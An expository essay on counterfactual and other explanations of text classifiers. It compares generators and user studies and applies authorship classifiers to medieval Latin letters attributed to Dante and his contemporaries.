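In the invented verdict classifier, deleting "not" from "not guilty" raises the probability of "convicted" from 0.20 to 0.80, which changes the prediction. A lawyer can follow this without knowing how any method divides credit between two words, because she sees two texts and the classifier's output for each.

A pair like this is a counterfactual explanation. The general idea is to find the text closest to the input that the classifier puts in another class, which McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write as a minimisation:

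$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is a candidate text, $f(x')$ is the class the classifier gives it, $y'$ is the other class, and $d$ is a distance, such as the number of words that differ.

Many programs use a softer version, which Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, credit to Wachter and colleagues. It replaces the condition with a penalty for missing a target probability $p_t$, so the program minimises

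$$\bigl(p(x') - p_t\bigr)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much each change adds to the total being minimized. For "not guilty", let the target be a probability of 1 for "convicted", and let $d$ count deleted words. Leaving the text alone gives a total of $(0.20 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Deleting "not" gives $0.04 + \lambda$, deleting "guilty" gives $0.25 + \lambda$, and deleting both gives $0.25 + 2\lambda$. Deleting "not" therefore gives the lowest total as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.60. Above that, the program returns the original text and no explanation.

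LIME also depends on a setting that the lawyer never sees, but a bad choice of $\lambda$ does less harm than a bad choice of that setting, because anyone can run the classifier on both texts and check that the class changes. A counterfactual that passes this check meets premise 1 in a narrow sense, since it correctly reports the classifier's outputs for two texts. Most problems begin when the reader tries to infer why the outputs differ.

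### Edited texts, real documents and tables of facts

The term "counterfactual explanation" is used for three different things. One is the edited counterfactual, which *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2023) illustrates with the film review "This is one of Polanski's best films". When "worst" replaces "best", a classifier no longer labels the review positive.

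For a letter that a classifier labels "not Dante", a retrieved counterfactual might be the most similar letter that the classifier labels "Dante".

A tabular counterfactual changes a value in a table of case facts. For example, if "months in detention" had been 3 instead of 48, the prediction would have been "no violation".

Edited counterfactuals can isolate a single word, but the edited text may be one that nobody would write. Retrieved counterfactuals avoid this problem. According to Delaney and colleagues, the earliest counterfactual methods worked this way, but they depended on the collection containing a close enough document. Even a close one differs from the input in many respects at once. Two medieval letters will have different recipients, dates and subjects, and the reader can't tell which difference mattered to the classifier. (A later section looks at retrieved letters by Dante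 and Boccaccio.)

In a table, each fact has its own column, so "one thing changed" has a precise meaning. But someone first has to read the case and fill in the columns, and the program that then classifies the rows is not strictly a text classifier. Most user tests of counterfactuals have used tables, so they are limited as evidence about text classifiers.

### How a program finds an edit

The simplest generators substitute words. Delaunay and colleagues built one called Growing Net, which looks up each word of the input in WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. Growing Net makes 2,000 copies of the text, replaces one random word in each with a linked word, and runs the classifier on all of them. If no copy changes the prediction, it replaces two words per copy, then three, and so on. Once some copies change the prediction, it picks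 the one closest in meaning to the original. An older method, SEDC, removes the words the classifier is most sensitive to. For the Polanski review, it kept "This is one of" and blanked out the rest.

Other generators use attribution scores to choose which words to mask, and a language model proposes replacements. CAT, introduced in *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021), chooses the words with integrated gradients and replaces them with BERT's suggestions. It also tries inserting new words next to the important ones. Unfaithful attribution scores are less of a problem here than in highlighting, because an edit only counts if it changes the classifier's output. They can still direct the search to the wrong words and produce a longer edit, or none.

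A more elaborate approach is to move through a hidden representation. The program turns the whole text into a list of numbers, shifts the numbers until the class changes, and decodes the result back into words. If $g$ is the encoding and $\varepsilon$ the shift, the new text is

$$x' = g^{-1}\bigl(g(x) + \varepsilon\bigr).$$

A small change in the numbers can greatly change the words, even though the decoder learned from real texts and is meant to produce a natural sentence. One such method, cfGAN, turned the Polanski review into "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all".

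A large language model can also generate counterfactuals. The FIZLE method uses GPT-4 Turbo for this, either in one step or by first prompting it to identify the words that matter and then to edit as few of them as possible. GPT-4 Turbo has no access to the classifier's inner workings, so its choice of words reflects its own estimate of which words matter.

### Validity, minimality and fluency

Validity and minimality are two of the three tests researchers usually apply to edited counterfactuals. Validity is whether the edit changes the predicted class. Researchers report it as a flip rate, the share of texts for which the generator found an edit that did so. Minimality is how little the edit changes the text, often measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In the Polanski review, changing "best" to "worst" alters one of seven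 words, so the distance divided by length is 0.14.

Fluency is whether the edited text reads naturally. The usual automatic measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words surprising:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Many papers use perplexity to measure "plausibility", meaning how realistic the edited text is. But the plausibility of an explanation is how well it matches an expert's reasons, so "realism" is the safer word here.

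McAleese and Keane applied these tests to five generators, using a BERT classifier and 1,000 short film reviews. HotFlip and CLOSS both use the classifier's gradients to choose substitutions, but CLOSS is limited to words that BERT predicts are likely in the position being changed. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised distance, so higher is better; for perplexity, lower is better.

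| Generator | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.75 | 489 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.53 | 139 |
| FIZLE, one step | 0.88 | 0.70 | 277 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 0.85 | 0.72 | 312 |

A different method did best in each column. HotFlip stayed closest to the original but produced the least natural sentences, because it selects the word that most changes the classifier's output, regardless of whether the sentence still reads naturally. Polyjuice produced the most natural sentences, partly because it rewrote so much of the review, but it failed to change the predicted class about two times in three.

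GPT-4 Turbo looks like a good compromise on film reviews, but it did much worse at judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. There the two FIZLE variants changed the class only 42% and 26% of the time, compared with 99% for CLOSS. A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo edits whatever would change a human reader's mind, which works only if the classifier reacts to a text roughly as a person would. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a newer one may well write better edits, but it would have the same problem unless it could test them on the classifier.

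This failure is dangerous for an expert. A lawyer might read a fluent, legally sensible edit of her client's case and take it to show what would have changed the prediction. If nobody ran the classifier on the edited text, she has learned only how GPT-4 Turbo handles human rights law.

### Explaining one black box with another

Delaunay and colleagues asked whether the more elaborate generators are worth using. They compared transparent methods, which add, remove or replace words directly, with opaque ones, which work on a hidden representation. The tasks were to recognise fake news headlines, the sentiment of film reviews, and spam. These are the flip rates for a BERT-family classifier on 100 texts per task.

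| Generator | Type | Fake news | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | transparent | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Growing Net | transparent | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Growing Language | mostly transparent | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Polyjuice | partly opaque | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| xSPELLS | opaque | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| cfGAN | opaque | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

cfGAN produced the most fluent text as measured by perplexity, but it changed the predicted class only 3% to 50% of the time across the three tasks and three types of classifier. Fluent text is easier to generate when it doesn't have to change the prediction.

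The paper concludes that opaque methods add complexity without a significant gain in performance. The flip rates alone don't quite establish this, because xSPELLS matched Growing Net on film reviews and beat it on spam. Stronger support comes from the size of the edits: xSPELLS changed the original texts more than any other method, whereas a counterfactual should change as little as possible. It was also slower, taking 16 to 24 seconds per explanation for this classifier, compared with 7 to 11 for Growing Net. cfGAN needed about one second, but only after more than an hour of training for each task. Growing Net and Growing Language are the authors' own methods, so the conclusion should be treated with some caution.

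The texts averaged between 12 and 21 words, and it isn't clear how well word substitution would work on the texts that lawyers and philologists study. The classification of a film review often depends on one adjective with an obvious opposite. A statement of facts is far longer, and Chemmengath and colleagues observe that longer texts often need several changes before the predicted class changes. The method is even less suited to the authorship classifier that used 1,000 sequences of two or three characters. A few dozen changes of spelling might change its prediction, but the result would be Latin that no author wrote, and it is hard to base an argument on "Dante would have to use fewer of these letter pairs". This is one reason to prefer retrieved documents for questions of style.

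### What central bank staff made of the edits

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, tested counterfactual generators on specialist texts and showed some of the results to specialists. The texts were sentences from the speeches, minutes and press conferences of the US committee that sets interest rates. A classifier had learned to label each sentence "hawkish" (leaning towards tighter policy), "dovish" (leaning towards looser policy) or "neutral". Three generators each produced up to five edits per sentence, and the researchers kept the edit that the classifier placed most confidently in the target class, or a random one if it placed none there.

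Lay people rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences, and central bank employees rated the fluency and realism of a subset of only five samples. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5. RELITC edits text by masking words and filling in the blanks, while PPLM edits it through a hidden representation.

| | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
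| Perplexity | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Fluency, lay raters | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, bank staff | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Realism, bank staff | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the generators in the reverse order of their human fluency ratings. PPLM had by far the best perplexity score, yet both groups of people found its sentences the least fluent, and the staff complained that many of them stopped in the middle. RELITC had the worst score but the highest fluency ratings. Across individual edits, perplexity had almost no correlation with fluency ratings, but smaller edits were rated more fluent. The fluency figures in the two comparisons above therefore deserve less weight than the flip rates, which can be measured without human judges.

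The realism ratings are the more important result for domain experts. RELITC produced the most fluent sentences but misused the vocabulary of monetary policy. The staff pointed to terms that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence, mistakes a lay reader could miss. Polyjuice, which rarely used specialist words, got the highest realism rating, but even that was a poor 2.45 out of 5. Similar misuse of terms seems likely in law, where a language model might use "detained" and "arrested" interchangeably. The researchers suggest testing legal texts next.

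With only five samples, the differences between generators in the staff's ratings could easily be due to chance. The study also measured what people thought of the edited sentences, but not whether reading them helped the staff understand the classifier better.

Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, giving it a few example sentences from each class. It had the highest flip rate of any method, and its edits seemed realistic, though they were longer than RELITC's. The researchers doubt that such edits teach the reader much about the classifier, since GPT-4o writes them without reference to how the classifier works. That seems slightly too harsh, because an edit that flips the class shows how the classifier behaves, whoever wrote it. But if GPT-4o rewrites half a sentence, the reader doesn't know which of the changes the classifier reacted to.

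### "Why this rather than that?"

The main argument for counterfactuals comes from psychology. McAleese and Keane cite a review by Miller, which found that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, and that they settle for one or two causes out of many. A counterfactual answers that sort of question, but highlighting a hundred words doesn't. Lawyers already reason this way when they distinguish a precedent by pointing to a fact that made it come out differently.

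However, the explanation has to contrast the predicted class with the alternative the expert has in mind. If a classifier chooses between Dante, Petrarch and Boccaccio, "why Dante rather than Petrarch?" and "why Dante rather than Boccaccio?" may have different answers. Some generators let the user name the alternative, but CAT picks it automatically.

Another common argument for counterfactuals is that they tell people what to do. In an example from Delaney and colleagues, an applicant refused a two-year loan of $5,000 learns that a one-year loan of $4,500 would have been approved, and can apply again. This does little for the experts considered here. A lawyer can't shorten a detention that has already taken place, and a scholar can't revise Dante's letters. They can only use the counterfactual to judge the classifier.

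#### Many answers to one question

Most texts have more than one counterfactual. Suppose a classifier outputs "violation" only if the facts mention both a long detention and the lack of a lawyer. Removing either fact changes the prediction, so there are two equally short counterfactuals. Someone who sees only one of them learns half of the rule. If either fact were enough on its own, removing one would not change the prediction, and the shortest counterfactual would remove both.

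Chemmengath and colleagues give an example from a real classifier of news headlines, which labelled "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as science and technology. Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changed the label to business. Replacing "time" with "investment" did too, but that change leaves the headline's subject the same and explains much less.

To choose better edits, CAT runs 42 further classifiers that recognise topics such as medicine or politics, and it favours edits that clearly change a few topics. It then lists these topics next to the edit. When "influenza" replaced "discovered" in "New Human Species Discovered", for example, the list showed that medicine had gone up and cryptography had gone down. The change in medicine is helpful, but the change in cryptography suggests that the topic classifiers have quirks of their own, which the reader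 must now also interpret.

One could instead show several counterfactuals and let the expert compare them. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, cites a study of loan decisions that found better understanding with several counterfactuals than with one. Showing several also seems more honest when the expert is a lawyer, since she can at least see that no single edit is the reason for the prediction, though she has more to read.

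#### Edits that exploit a quirk

HotFlip began as a way of attacking classifiers, which makes sense because the smallest edit that changes a prediction may have nothing to do with the text's subject. In one of CAT's examples, replacing "file" with "salary" moved a headline from technology to sports. The headline was about a court decision on file swapping and the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and the classifier apparently treated Kazaa as a sports team.

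According to McAleese and Keane, an adversarial attack should be imperceptible, while a counterfactual explanation should be noticeable, realistic and understandable. Generators can enforce realism by allowing only likely words, as CLOSS does. But if the classifier reacts to an odd word, such a generator will hide that reaction. Knowing about it would help someone who is checking whether the classifier is sound, but someone who wants to know which facts of a case matter will find it useless or, worse, invent a legal reason for it.

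A quirky edit is also weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, although premise 4 relies on it as such evidence. CLOSS could flip 96% of film reviews and 99% of the question pairs. If a small edit can overturn nearly every prediction, finding one is almost no help in judging whether a particular prediction is correct. The expert would need the edits to look different for right and wrong predictions, and none of these comparisons of generators examined whether they do.

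#### Edits that change several things at once

A fluent edit can change the meaning of a text in more than one way. Replacing "prisoner" with "patient" in a statement of facts changes the person's legal status, the kind of institution, the reason for being there and the law that applies. The prediction may change because of any of these.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, point out that it is often far from obvious what a text with one attribute changed and everything else unchanged would even look like. Their answer is to skip the text. They take the list of numbers that BERT produces for it and split this into a part $x^{\parallel}$, which a linear formula could use to recover the attribute, and a part $x^{\perp}$, which reveals nothing about the attribute to such a formula. They leave $x^{\perp}$ alone. For $x^{\parallel}$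 they substitute the value that one would expect, given $x^{\perp}$, in texts whose attribute has the other value $z$:

$$x^{\parallel}_{Z \leftarrow z} = W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z).$$

They estimate $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ by ordinary regression on real texts that have the value $z$. They then run the classifier on the altered numbers. A lawyer could use this method to ask whether a prediction would change if the applicant were a woman, without rewriting the facts.

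The approach needs texts labeled for the attribute, and it removes only the information that a linear formula can find. It also doesn't produce a second text that the expert can read and judge for herself, which is the main attraction of a counterfactual. She gets a cleaner answer, but she has to think of the question in advance and trust the answer without being able to check it.

### What user tests have measured

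Chemmengath and colleagues ran two studies on news headlines, with 37 and 38 participants who had backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics. Participants saw headlines with counterfactuals from different generators and had to say which of four classes the classifier had given each headline, or that they couldn't tell. This measures, at least roughly, how well they understood the classifier. They also rated each generator for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability. These ratings measure preference.

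In the first study, participants guessed the label significantly more often with CAT's counterfactuals than with those of an earlier generator, GYC, even without CAT's list of topics. In the second, CAT also did better than MiCE, another mask-and-refill method, but by a smaller margin. CAT had the highest ratings in both studies.

No group saw the headlines without counterfactuals, so the studies compare good edits with worse ones and can't show that seeing an edit is better than seeing none. This matters because people can usually tell a headline's topic by reading it, so they would guess many of the labels correctly without a counterfactual. Still, these are the only user tests described here that used text and measured understanding.

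Delaney and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence, nearly all of it from tables and images, and found it mixed. According to a survey they cite, fewer than a third of papers on counterfactuals included any user testing, and only about 7% compared rival methods. In one of the more favourable experiments, people using a simulated drink-driving app became better at predicting its output for new cases after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing causal explanations or none. In another, counterfactuals helped more than no explanation but no more than other kinds of explanation.

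Other studies found no benefit. In a carefully controlled experiment with a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin, counterfactuals didn't improve people's ability to predict the right answer, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. In two further studies, people were less accurate when a task required them to reason with counterfactuals, and in one they were also slower. In a study of 1,150 people whose doodles a program tried to recognise, examples from the correct class improved their understanding of the program, but examples from other classes did not. Delaney and colleagues suspect that the problem was showing several other classes at once. If they are right, this may count against the advice to show several counterfactuals.

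In a 2026 laboratory study, Kölmel and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they can steer the counterfactuals themselves. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour with an abstract table, whose columns were named only with letters so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Columns A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E did not. One group got counterfactuals with fixed settings, another got settings that the program varied at random, and a third used sliders to choose which columns should change.

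Afterwards, the students had to name the columns that mattered, predict outcomes for new rows, and say which change would reverse an outcome. The groups scored 7.73, 7.67 and 7.43 out of 10, and the differences weren't significant. The students with sliders had explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they were more frustrated and rated their own understanding lower, at 3.05 out of 7 compared with 4.27. Students' ratings of their own understanding were therefore a poor guide to their scores. All three groups saw counterfactuals, so this study can't show whether counterfactuals helped either. Its data, with six lettered columns, was also very different from a legal judgment.

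There is also some evidence that counterfactual generators should not look for the smallest change. Delaney and colleagues showed people handwritten digits that a program had misread, such as a 5 it had read as a 3, and asked them to edit the image so that the program would get it right. People made larger changes than the generators did, and their digits were closer to typical examples of the correct digit. If philologists think the same way, a letter that is typical of Dante may be more useful to them than one that the classifier only just attributes to him.

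## Disputed authorship: what explanations give scholars of historical texts

A philologist understands an explanation if she can say what it shows about the text's author. Setzu and colleagues examined how well existing methods help her do this. They trained classifiers on medieval Latin, applied three kinds of explanation to them, and asked what each would offer a scholar who knows the texts but not machine learning.

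### Three tasks and five authors

Authorship identification comes in three forms. In attribution, the classifier predicts who wrote a text from a list of candidates. In verification, it predicts whether a particular candidate wrote the text. In same-authorship verification, it predicts whether two texts have the same author, who may be unknown.

Setzu and colleagues took their texts from the same collections as the "Dante or not Dante" classifier that rejected the letter to Henry VII. They kept five authors: Dante, his son Pietro Alighieri, Giovanni Boccaccio, Benvenuto da Imola, who lectured on Dante's poem, and Pier della Vigna, chancellor to the emperor Frederick II. They removed quotations from other writers and anything not in Latin, then split the remaining text into 2,729 passages of ten sentences. They used 90% of the passages for training and 10% for testing.

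For each task, they trained a linear classifier, which used 1,000 sequences of two or three characters, and a neural classifier. The neural classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, in a version already trained on Latin. In the verification task, the candidate author was Dante.

| Task | Linear, accuracy | Linear, F1 | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.963 |
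| Verification | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| Same authorship | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.956 |

An accuracy of 0.985 on about 273 test passages means about four mistakes. In attribution, the two classifiers' scores differ by only about three passages. Four wrong predictions are far too few to show a pattern, so it is hard to test premise 4, that explanations look different when the prediction is wrong.

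The scores may also be too high. The researchers split the passages at random, so a classifier could be trained on one part of a work and tested on another part with the same subject and many of the same names. It does not have this advantage when it classifies a disputed letter.

### The weight of "ae"

Setzu and colleagues used the linear classifier's weights to explain same-authorship verification. In this task, each feature's value is how much its frequency differs between the two texts. If "ae" is common in one text and rare in the other, its value is high.

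The letters "ae" had the largest weight (−4.792), followed by "ae" at the end of a word (−3.976). The next largest, for "ait", was only −1.725. A negative weight pushes the prediction towards "different authors", so the classifier treats a difference in the use of "ae" as strong evidence that two people wrote the texts.

Setzu and colleagues connect this with a change in spelling. Ancient writers spelled the diphthong "ae", and medieval scholars began to write "e" instead. Setzu and colleagues print a letter by Pier della Vigna that has "Terrae Sanctae" and one by Boccaccio that has "sacre theologie" instead of the classical "sacrae theologiae".

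A philologist can understand this explanation, but she would probably want to know whether the spelling is the author's. Medieval copyists often changed the spelling of what they copied, and modern editors often regularise it. If each author's works come from a different edition, the classifier could do well in the test by using "ae" to tell the editions apart. The weight is faithful in either case, because it correctly reflects what the classifier uses.

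Some other weights have no obvious meaning. "Gab" has a weight of +0.193, so a bigger difference in its use counts as evidence that the texts have the *same* author. Setzu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and speculate that such features together set a threshold that the evidence for different authors has to exceed.

#### Why ten features are not enough

The classifier starts from a constant of 2.29 and predicts "same author" if the total stays above zero. Suppose two texts differ by 0.50 on "ae" and by 0.25 on "ae" at the end of a word. These features contribute −2.40 and −0.99, which brings the total to −1.10. The prediction is then "different authors" unless the other features reverse it. If both differences are 0.25, the total is +0.10, and the other 998 features can easily push it further above zero or below it. A scholar who saw only the two largest weights couldn't tell what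 decided the second case.

Setzu and colleagues found this problem in real texts. They took two pairs of passages with the same author and two with different authors, and calculated scores for the five features with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. Many of the features with positive weights did not occur in these passages. Those with negative weights had fairly high values in two of the pairs and very low values in the others, regardless of whether the authors were the same. The researchers conclude that a short list gives an incomplete and therefore wrong picture, especially to someone who doesn't know machine learning. They would rather let the scholar explore all 1,000 features, which would be more accurate but a lot of work.

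They also removed features from the classifier one at a time, starting with the largest weights. The classifier became useless after very few removals, much sooner than when they removed features at random. This shows that the ranking is informative, but not that a few features contain most of the evidence about authorship. The researchers didn't retrain the classifier, so the constant stayed at 2.29. Without the large negative weights, little could bring a pair's score below zero, and the classifier would probably have labeled almost every pair "same author".

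### Probing for syntax, rhythm and genre

RoBERTa has no list of named features with weights, so Setzu and colleagues explained it by probing, which tests whether a network's internal numbers contain a property chosen by the researcher. They ran each passage through the network, kept the numbers it produced, and trained a second, very simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from those numbers alone. If a classifier this simple succeeds, the information must be easy to find in the numbers.

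They probed the attribution classifier for five properties.

| Property | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|
| Patterns of word classes, such as adjective, noun, noun, adjective, noun | 0.84–0.90 |
| Patterns of long and short syllables | 0.60–0.67 |
| Use of function words, such as "et" and "non" (six groups of texts) | 0.62 |
| Distribution of word lengths (six groups of texts) | 0.49 |
| Genre (letter or other work) | 0.98 |

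These properties are much closer to a philologist's own vocabulary than "gab" is. She can also suggest properties she considers important and see whether the probe finds them. But either a program must be able to recognise the property or somebody has to label the passages by hand. A program can easily count adverbs, but marking every passage for irony by hand would take a long time.

The probe identified genre with 97.9% accuracy. Setzu and colleagues treat this as a possible warning, since a classifier shouldn't attribute a text to someone merely because he often wrote in that genre.

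But the probe shows only that genre can be inferred from the network's numbers, not that the classifier uses it. Genre and author also overlap in these texts, since Pier della Vigna appears only among the letters, and Benvenuto and Pietro only among the other works. A probe could therefore infer the genre of everything these three wrote even if the network recognised them purely by style. The result would be the same if the network relied on genre, which would help it considerably in telling the five authors apart. Dante and Boccaccio wrote in both genres, so one way to separate these possibilities would be to train on their letters and test on their other works.

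The result for syntax has a similar weakness. RoBERTa had learned Latin before it was trained to recognise authors, so it may already have encoded word classes. Probing the network before that training would show whether the training made any difference, but Setzu and colleagues report only the results from afterwards.

### A crusade letter and its neighbours

Philologists routinely compare real documents, so retrieved examples should suit them well. Setzu and colleagues picked a random test passage, which came from a letter by Pier della Vigna. They then retrieved the most similar training passage that was also "not Dante" (the "factual") and the most similar passage by Dante (the "counterfactual"). The linear classifier and RoBERTa measure similarity differently, but both led to the same two passages.

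Della Vigna wrote his letter in the emperor's name to tell the princes of the world about an attack on Jerusalem. In the factual, a letter to an official of the King of Sicily, Boccaccio recalls a stay in Naples. In the counterfactual, Dante refuses to return to Florence from exile on dishonourable terms.

The themes of della Vigna's and Boccaccio's letters look completely different. After a closer reading, Setzu and colleagues noticed that both refer to religious orders and political relations. They found political concepts in Dante's letter too. The program had only returned the letters, so the researchers had to find these similarities themselves. Anyone who looks for a likeness between two medieval letters will probably find several. For example, both of these mention Jerusalem and a ruler called Frederick. The reader can't tell which likeness, if any, affected the classifier.

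Oddly, the passage most similar to Della Vigna's was by Boccaccio, who lived a century later, even though Della Vigna wrote more of the letter collection than anyone else. This suggests that similarity here doesn't mainly reflect an author's personal style. Setzu and colleagues suspect that the classifiers may be responding to subject matter, which is consistent with the genre probe's results.

*Interpretable Outputs* (2021), an essay in the journal *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, criticises classifiers that label a text by its nearest neighbours. Their method is simple to understand, but the essay objects that they return similar texts without showing what makes them similar. Setzu and colleagues tried to show this by colouring the ten character sequences that differed least between the letters. The colouring tells the scholar more about the similarity, but she still has to interpret the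 character sequences herself.

#### Why not write new examples?

Setzu and colleagues doubt that machine-written counterfactuals would be useful here, because a scholar would realistically care only about real documents.

This is a good reason not to study generated letters as examples of Dante's style, but small edits could still help test the classifier. A philologist who suspects that a prediction depends on spelling could change every "ae" to "e" in both texts and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes, she knows it depended on the spelling, even if no author would have written the edited version.

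#### Who judged the explanations

Setzu and colleagues report no user study. No philologist or historian outside the team rated the explanations, used them to predict the classifier's output, or relied on them to decide who wrote a text. The team's opinions about what would help or burden a scholar are informed guesses.

They call the explanations largely insufficient, even for a small dataset with five authors, and think that combining the methods would reduce the problem without solving it. They suggest working towards short written explanations, since scholars are most used to reading prose, but these explanations would still have to be faithful.

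### The coloured Epistle to Cangrande

Medievalists have a much more famous dispute over the Epistle to Cangrande, a Latin letter to the lord of Verona under Dante's name. (This is a different letter from the one to Henry VII, which bears Cangrande's signature.) It interprets the *Divine Comedy* and comments on the opening lines of the *Paradiso*. If it is genuine, it is Dante's only surviving analysis of the poem. Scholars have argued about who wrote it since the 19th century.

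Scholars who consider all or part of the text attributed to Dante a forgery point to clumsy or incoherent reasoning, and to differences in theme, style and rhythm between the first and second parts. Its defenders point to its consistent vocabulary and argument. They also say that a forger would have imitated Dante's prose more closely and avoided controversial interpretations.

Setzu and colleagues reproduce an explanation from an earlier study by Corbara, Moreo, Sebastiani and Tavoni, who ran each of the Epistle's 90 paragraphs through an authorship classifier. They then coloured each paragraph by its score, from green for more like Dante to red for less like him.

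This explanation fits the debate better than a list of letter sequences does, because scholars already disagree about whether only some sections are spurious. They can compare the colours with the sections they suspect, and a cluster of red paragraphs in the second part would be relevant to that disagreement.

The colours still need careful interpretation, because a paragraph's score on its own may differ from its contribution to the whole letter's score, and the classifier has little to count in a short paragraph. They also don't show why a paragraph scored as it did. Benvenuto and Pietro both wrote commentaries on the *Comedy*, so if the training texts include these as examples of "not Dante", a paragraph of commentary may turn red because it is commentary. We have no other Latin commentary by Dante on the poem to compare it with.

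Even if the classifier reliably marks a paragraph red for its unusual style, that wouldn't settle who wrote it. If the defenders are right that a forger would have copied Dante's habits, an unusual style is weaker evidence of forgery than it first appears. Scholars still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### What a stylistic cue is worth to a historian

The main difficulty with premise 2 is that historians argue from events and doctrine, while the classifier counts small features of style. A historian may read a faithful explanation, understand that the classifier relied on a certain pattern of syllables, and still not know whether that pattern is a good reason to reject Dante as the author.

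One reply is that stylistic evidence is valuable precisely because it is different. Let $h$ be the historical evidence, $s$ the stylistic evidence, $D$ the hypothesis that Dante wrote the letter, and $\bar{D}$ the hypothesis that he didn't. If $h$ and $s$ are independent once we know whether Dante wrote it, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid h,s)}{P(\bar{D}\mid h,s)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\bar{D})}\cdot\frac{P(h\mid D)}{P(h\mid \bar{D})}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid D)}{P(s\mid \bar{D})}.$$

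Suppose the odds start even, the historical evidence is three times as likely if Dante wrote the letter, and the stylistic evidence is six times as likely. Together, the two kinds of evidence make the odds 18 to 1 in his favour. But if the classifier was responding to the letter's political subject, which the historian had already counted, the stylistic evidence adds nothing and the odds are still 3 to 1.

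An explanation can help her avoid this mistake, even if the cue means nothing to her as a historian. She only needs to see that the cue isn't another form of evidence she has already used. "Ae" looks fairly safe because it has little to do with politics or theology, although it may still reflect an editor's habits. The genre probe and the retrieved letters suggest that RoBERTa's evidence may be less independent.

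The other reply is that explanations can suggest new hypotheses. Setzu and colleagues cite a linear classifier that recognised English texts by native speakers of Spanish. It gave a high weight to the misspelling "especial" because Spanish speakers tend to add an "e" before an initial "s" in English. This tendency is a general fact about how people write in a foreign language, and a linguist can check it without the classifier. Similarly, a philologist who sees the weight of "ae" could go back to the manuscripts to see which spelling the author used.

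Faithfulness matters less when a scholar uses explanations to find hypotheses, because she tests those hypotheses separately. If an explanation draws her attention to a real habit of Dante's, it doesn't matter much whether the classifier used it. But she may waste time on false leads. Among 1,000 letter sequences, a few will look interesting by chance, and an expert is good at thinking of reasons for them. Setzu and colleagues don't describe a case in which an explanation led to a new hypothesis about a disputed text that scholars later confirmed, so this benefit is still mostly unproven.

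Albrecht, Hulstijn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive and Social Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Digital History*, make a broader case for explanations in historical research. They note that historians have not widely adopted these methods, and that most existing applications give a fixed explanation without much regard for the user. They propose a system that would let historians build up their understanding through a series of interactive explanations. This would suit the problem with "ae", where one answer raises another question. But it would not supply the known right answers that, as they also point out, historians often lack when checking a program's output.

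### The ballads and the word "pdf"

*Interpretable Outputs* argues that explanation differs from interpretation because an explanation can succeed without resolving the ambiguities in the data, while an interpretation in the humanities often starts from them. The essay also borrows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's idea of a warrant, the usually unstated link between evidence and a claim. A list of important words is evidence about a classifier, but a literary scholar also needs a warrant for treating those words as signs of, say, a ballad.

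Its best example is a linear classifier that sorted early English texts into ballads, prayers and songs. The classifier labelled 92.3% of 2,000 test texts correctly. But the word with the highest weight for ballads was "pdf", at 3.644, ahead of "page" at 2.346 and "ballad" at 2.279. The digital files contained hidden comments marking the scanned pages, and these comments had accidentally ended up in the texts. The word "pdf" occurred 382 times in the training texts, mostly in the ballads.

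In this case the explanation clearly helped. A scholar needs no knowledge of machine learning to see that "pdf" doesn't belong in an early modern ballad, while the problem wasn't visible in the accuracy of 92.3%. This error was easy to recognise, though. If an editor's spelling had caused the same problem, the list might have shown "ae", which looks natural in a Latin text.

The essay then trains another type of classifier, naive Bayes, on the same texts. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 94%, but its list of important words for ballads was very different and began with "did", "thy" and "thou". If two classifiers can do about equally well with different words, it is unclear why either list should tell us what a ballad is.

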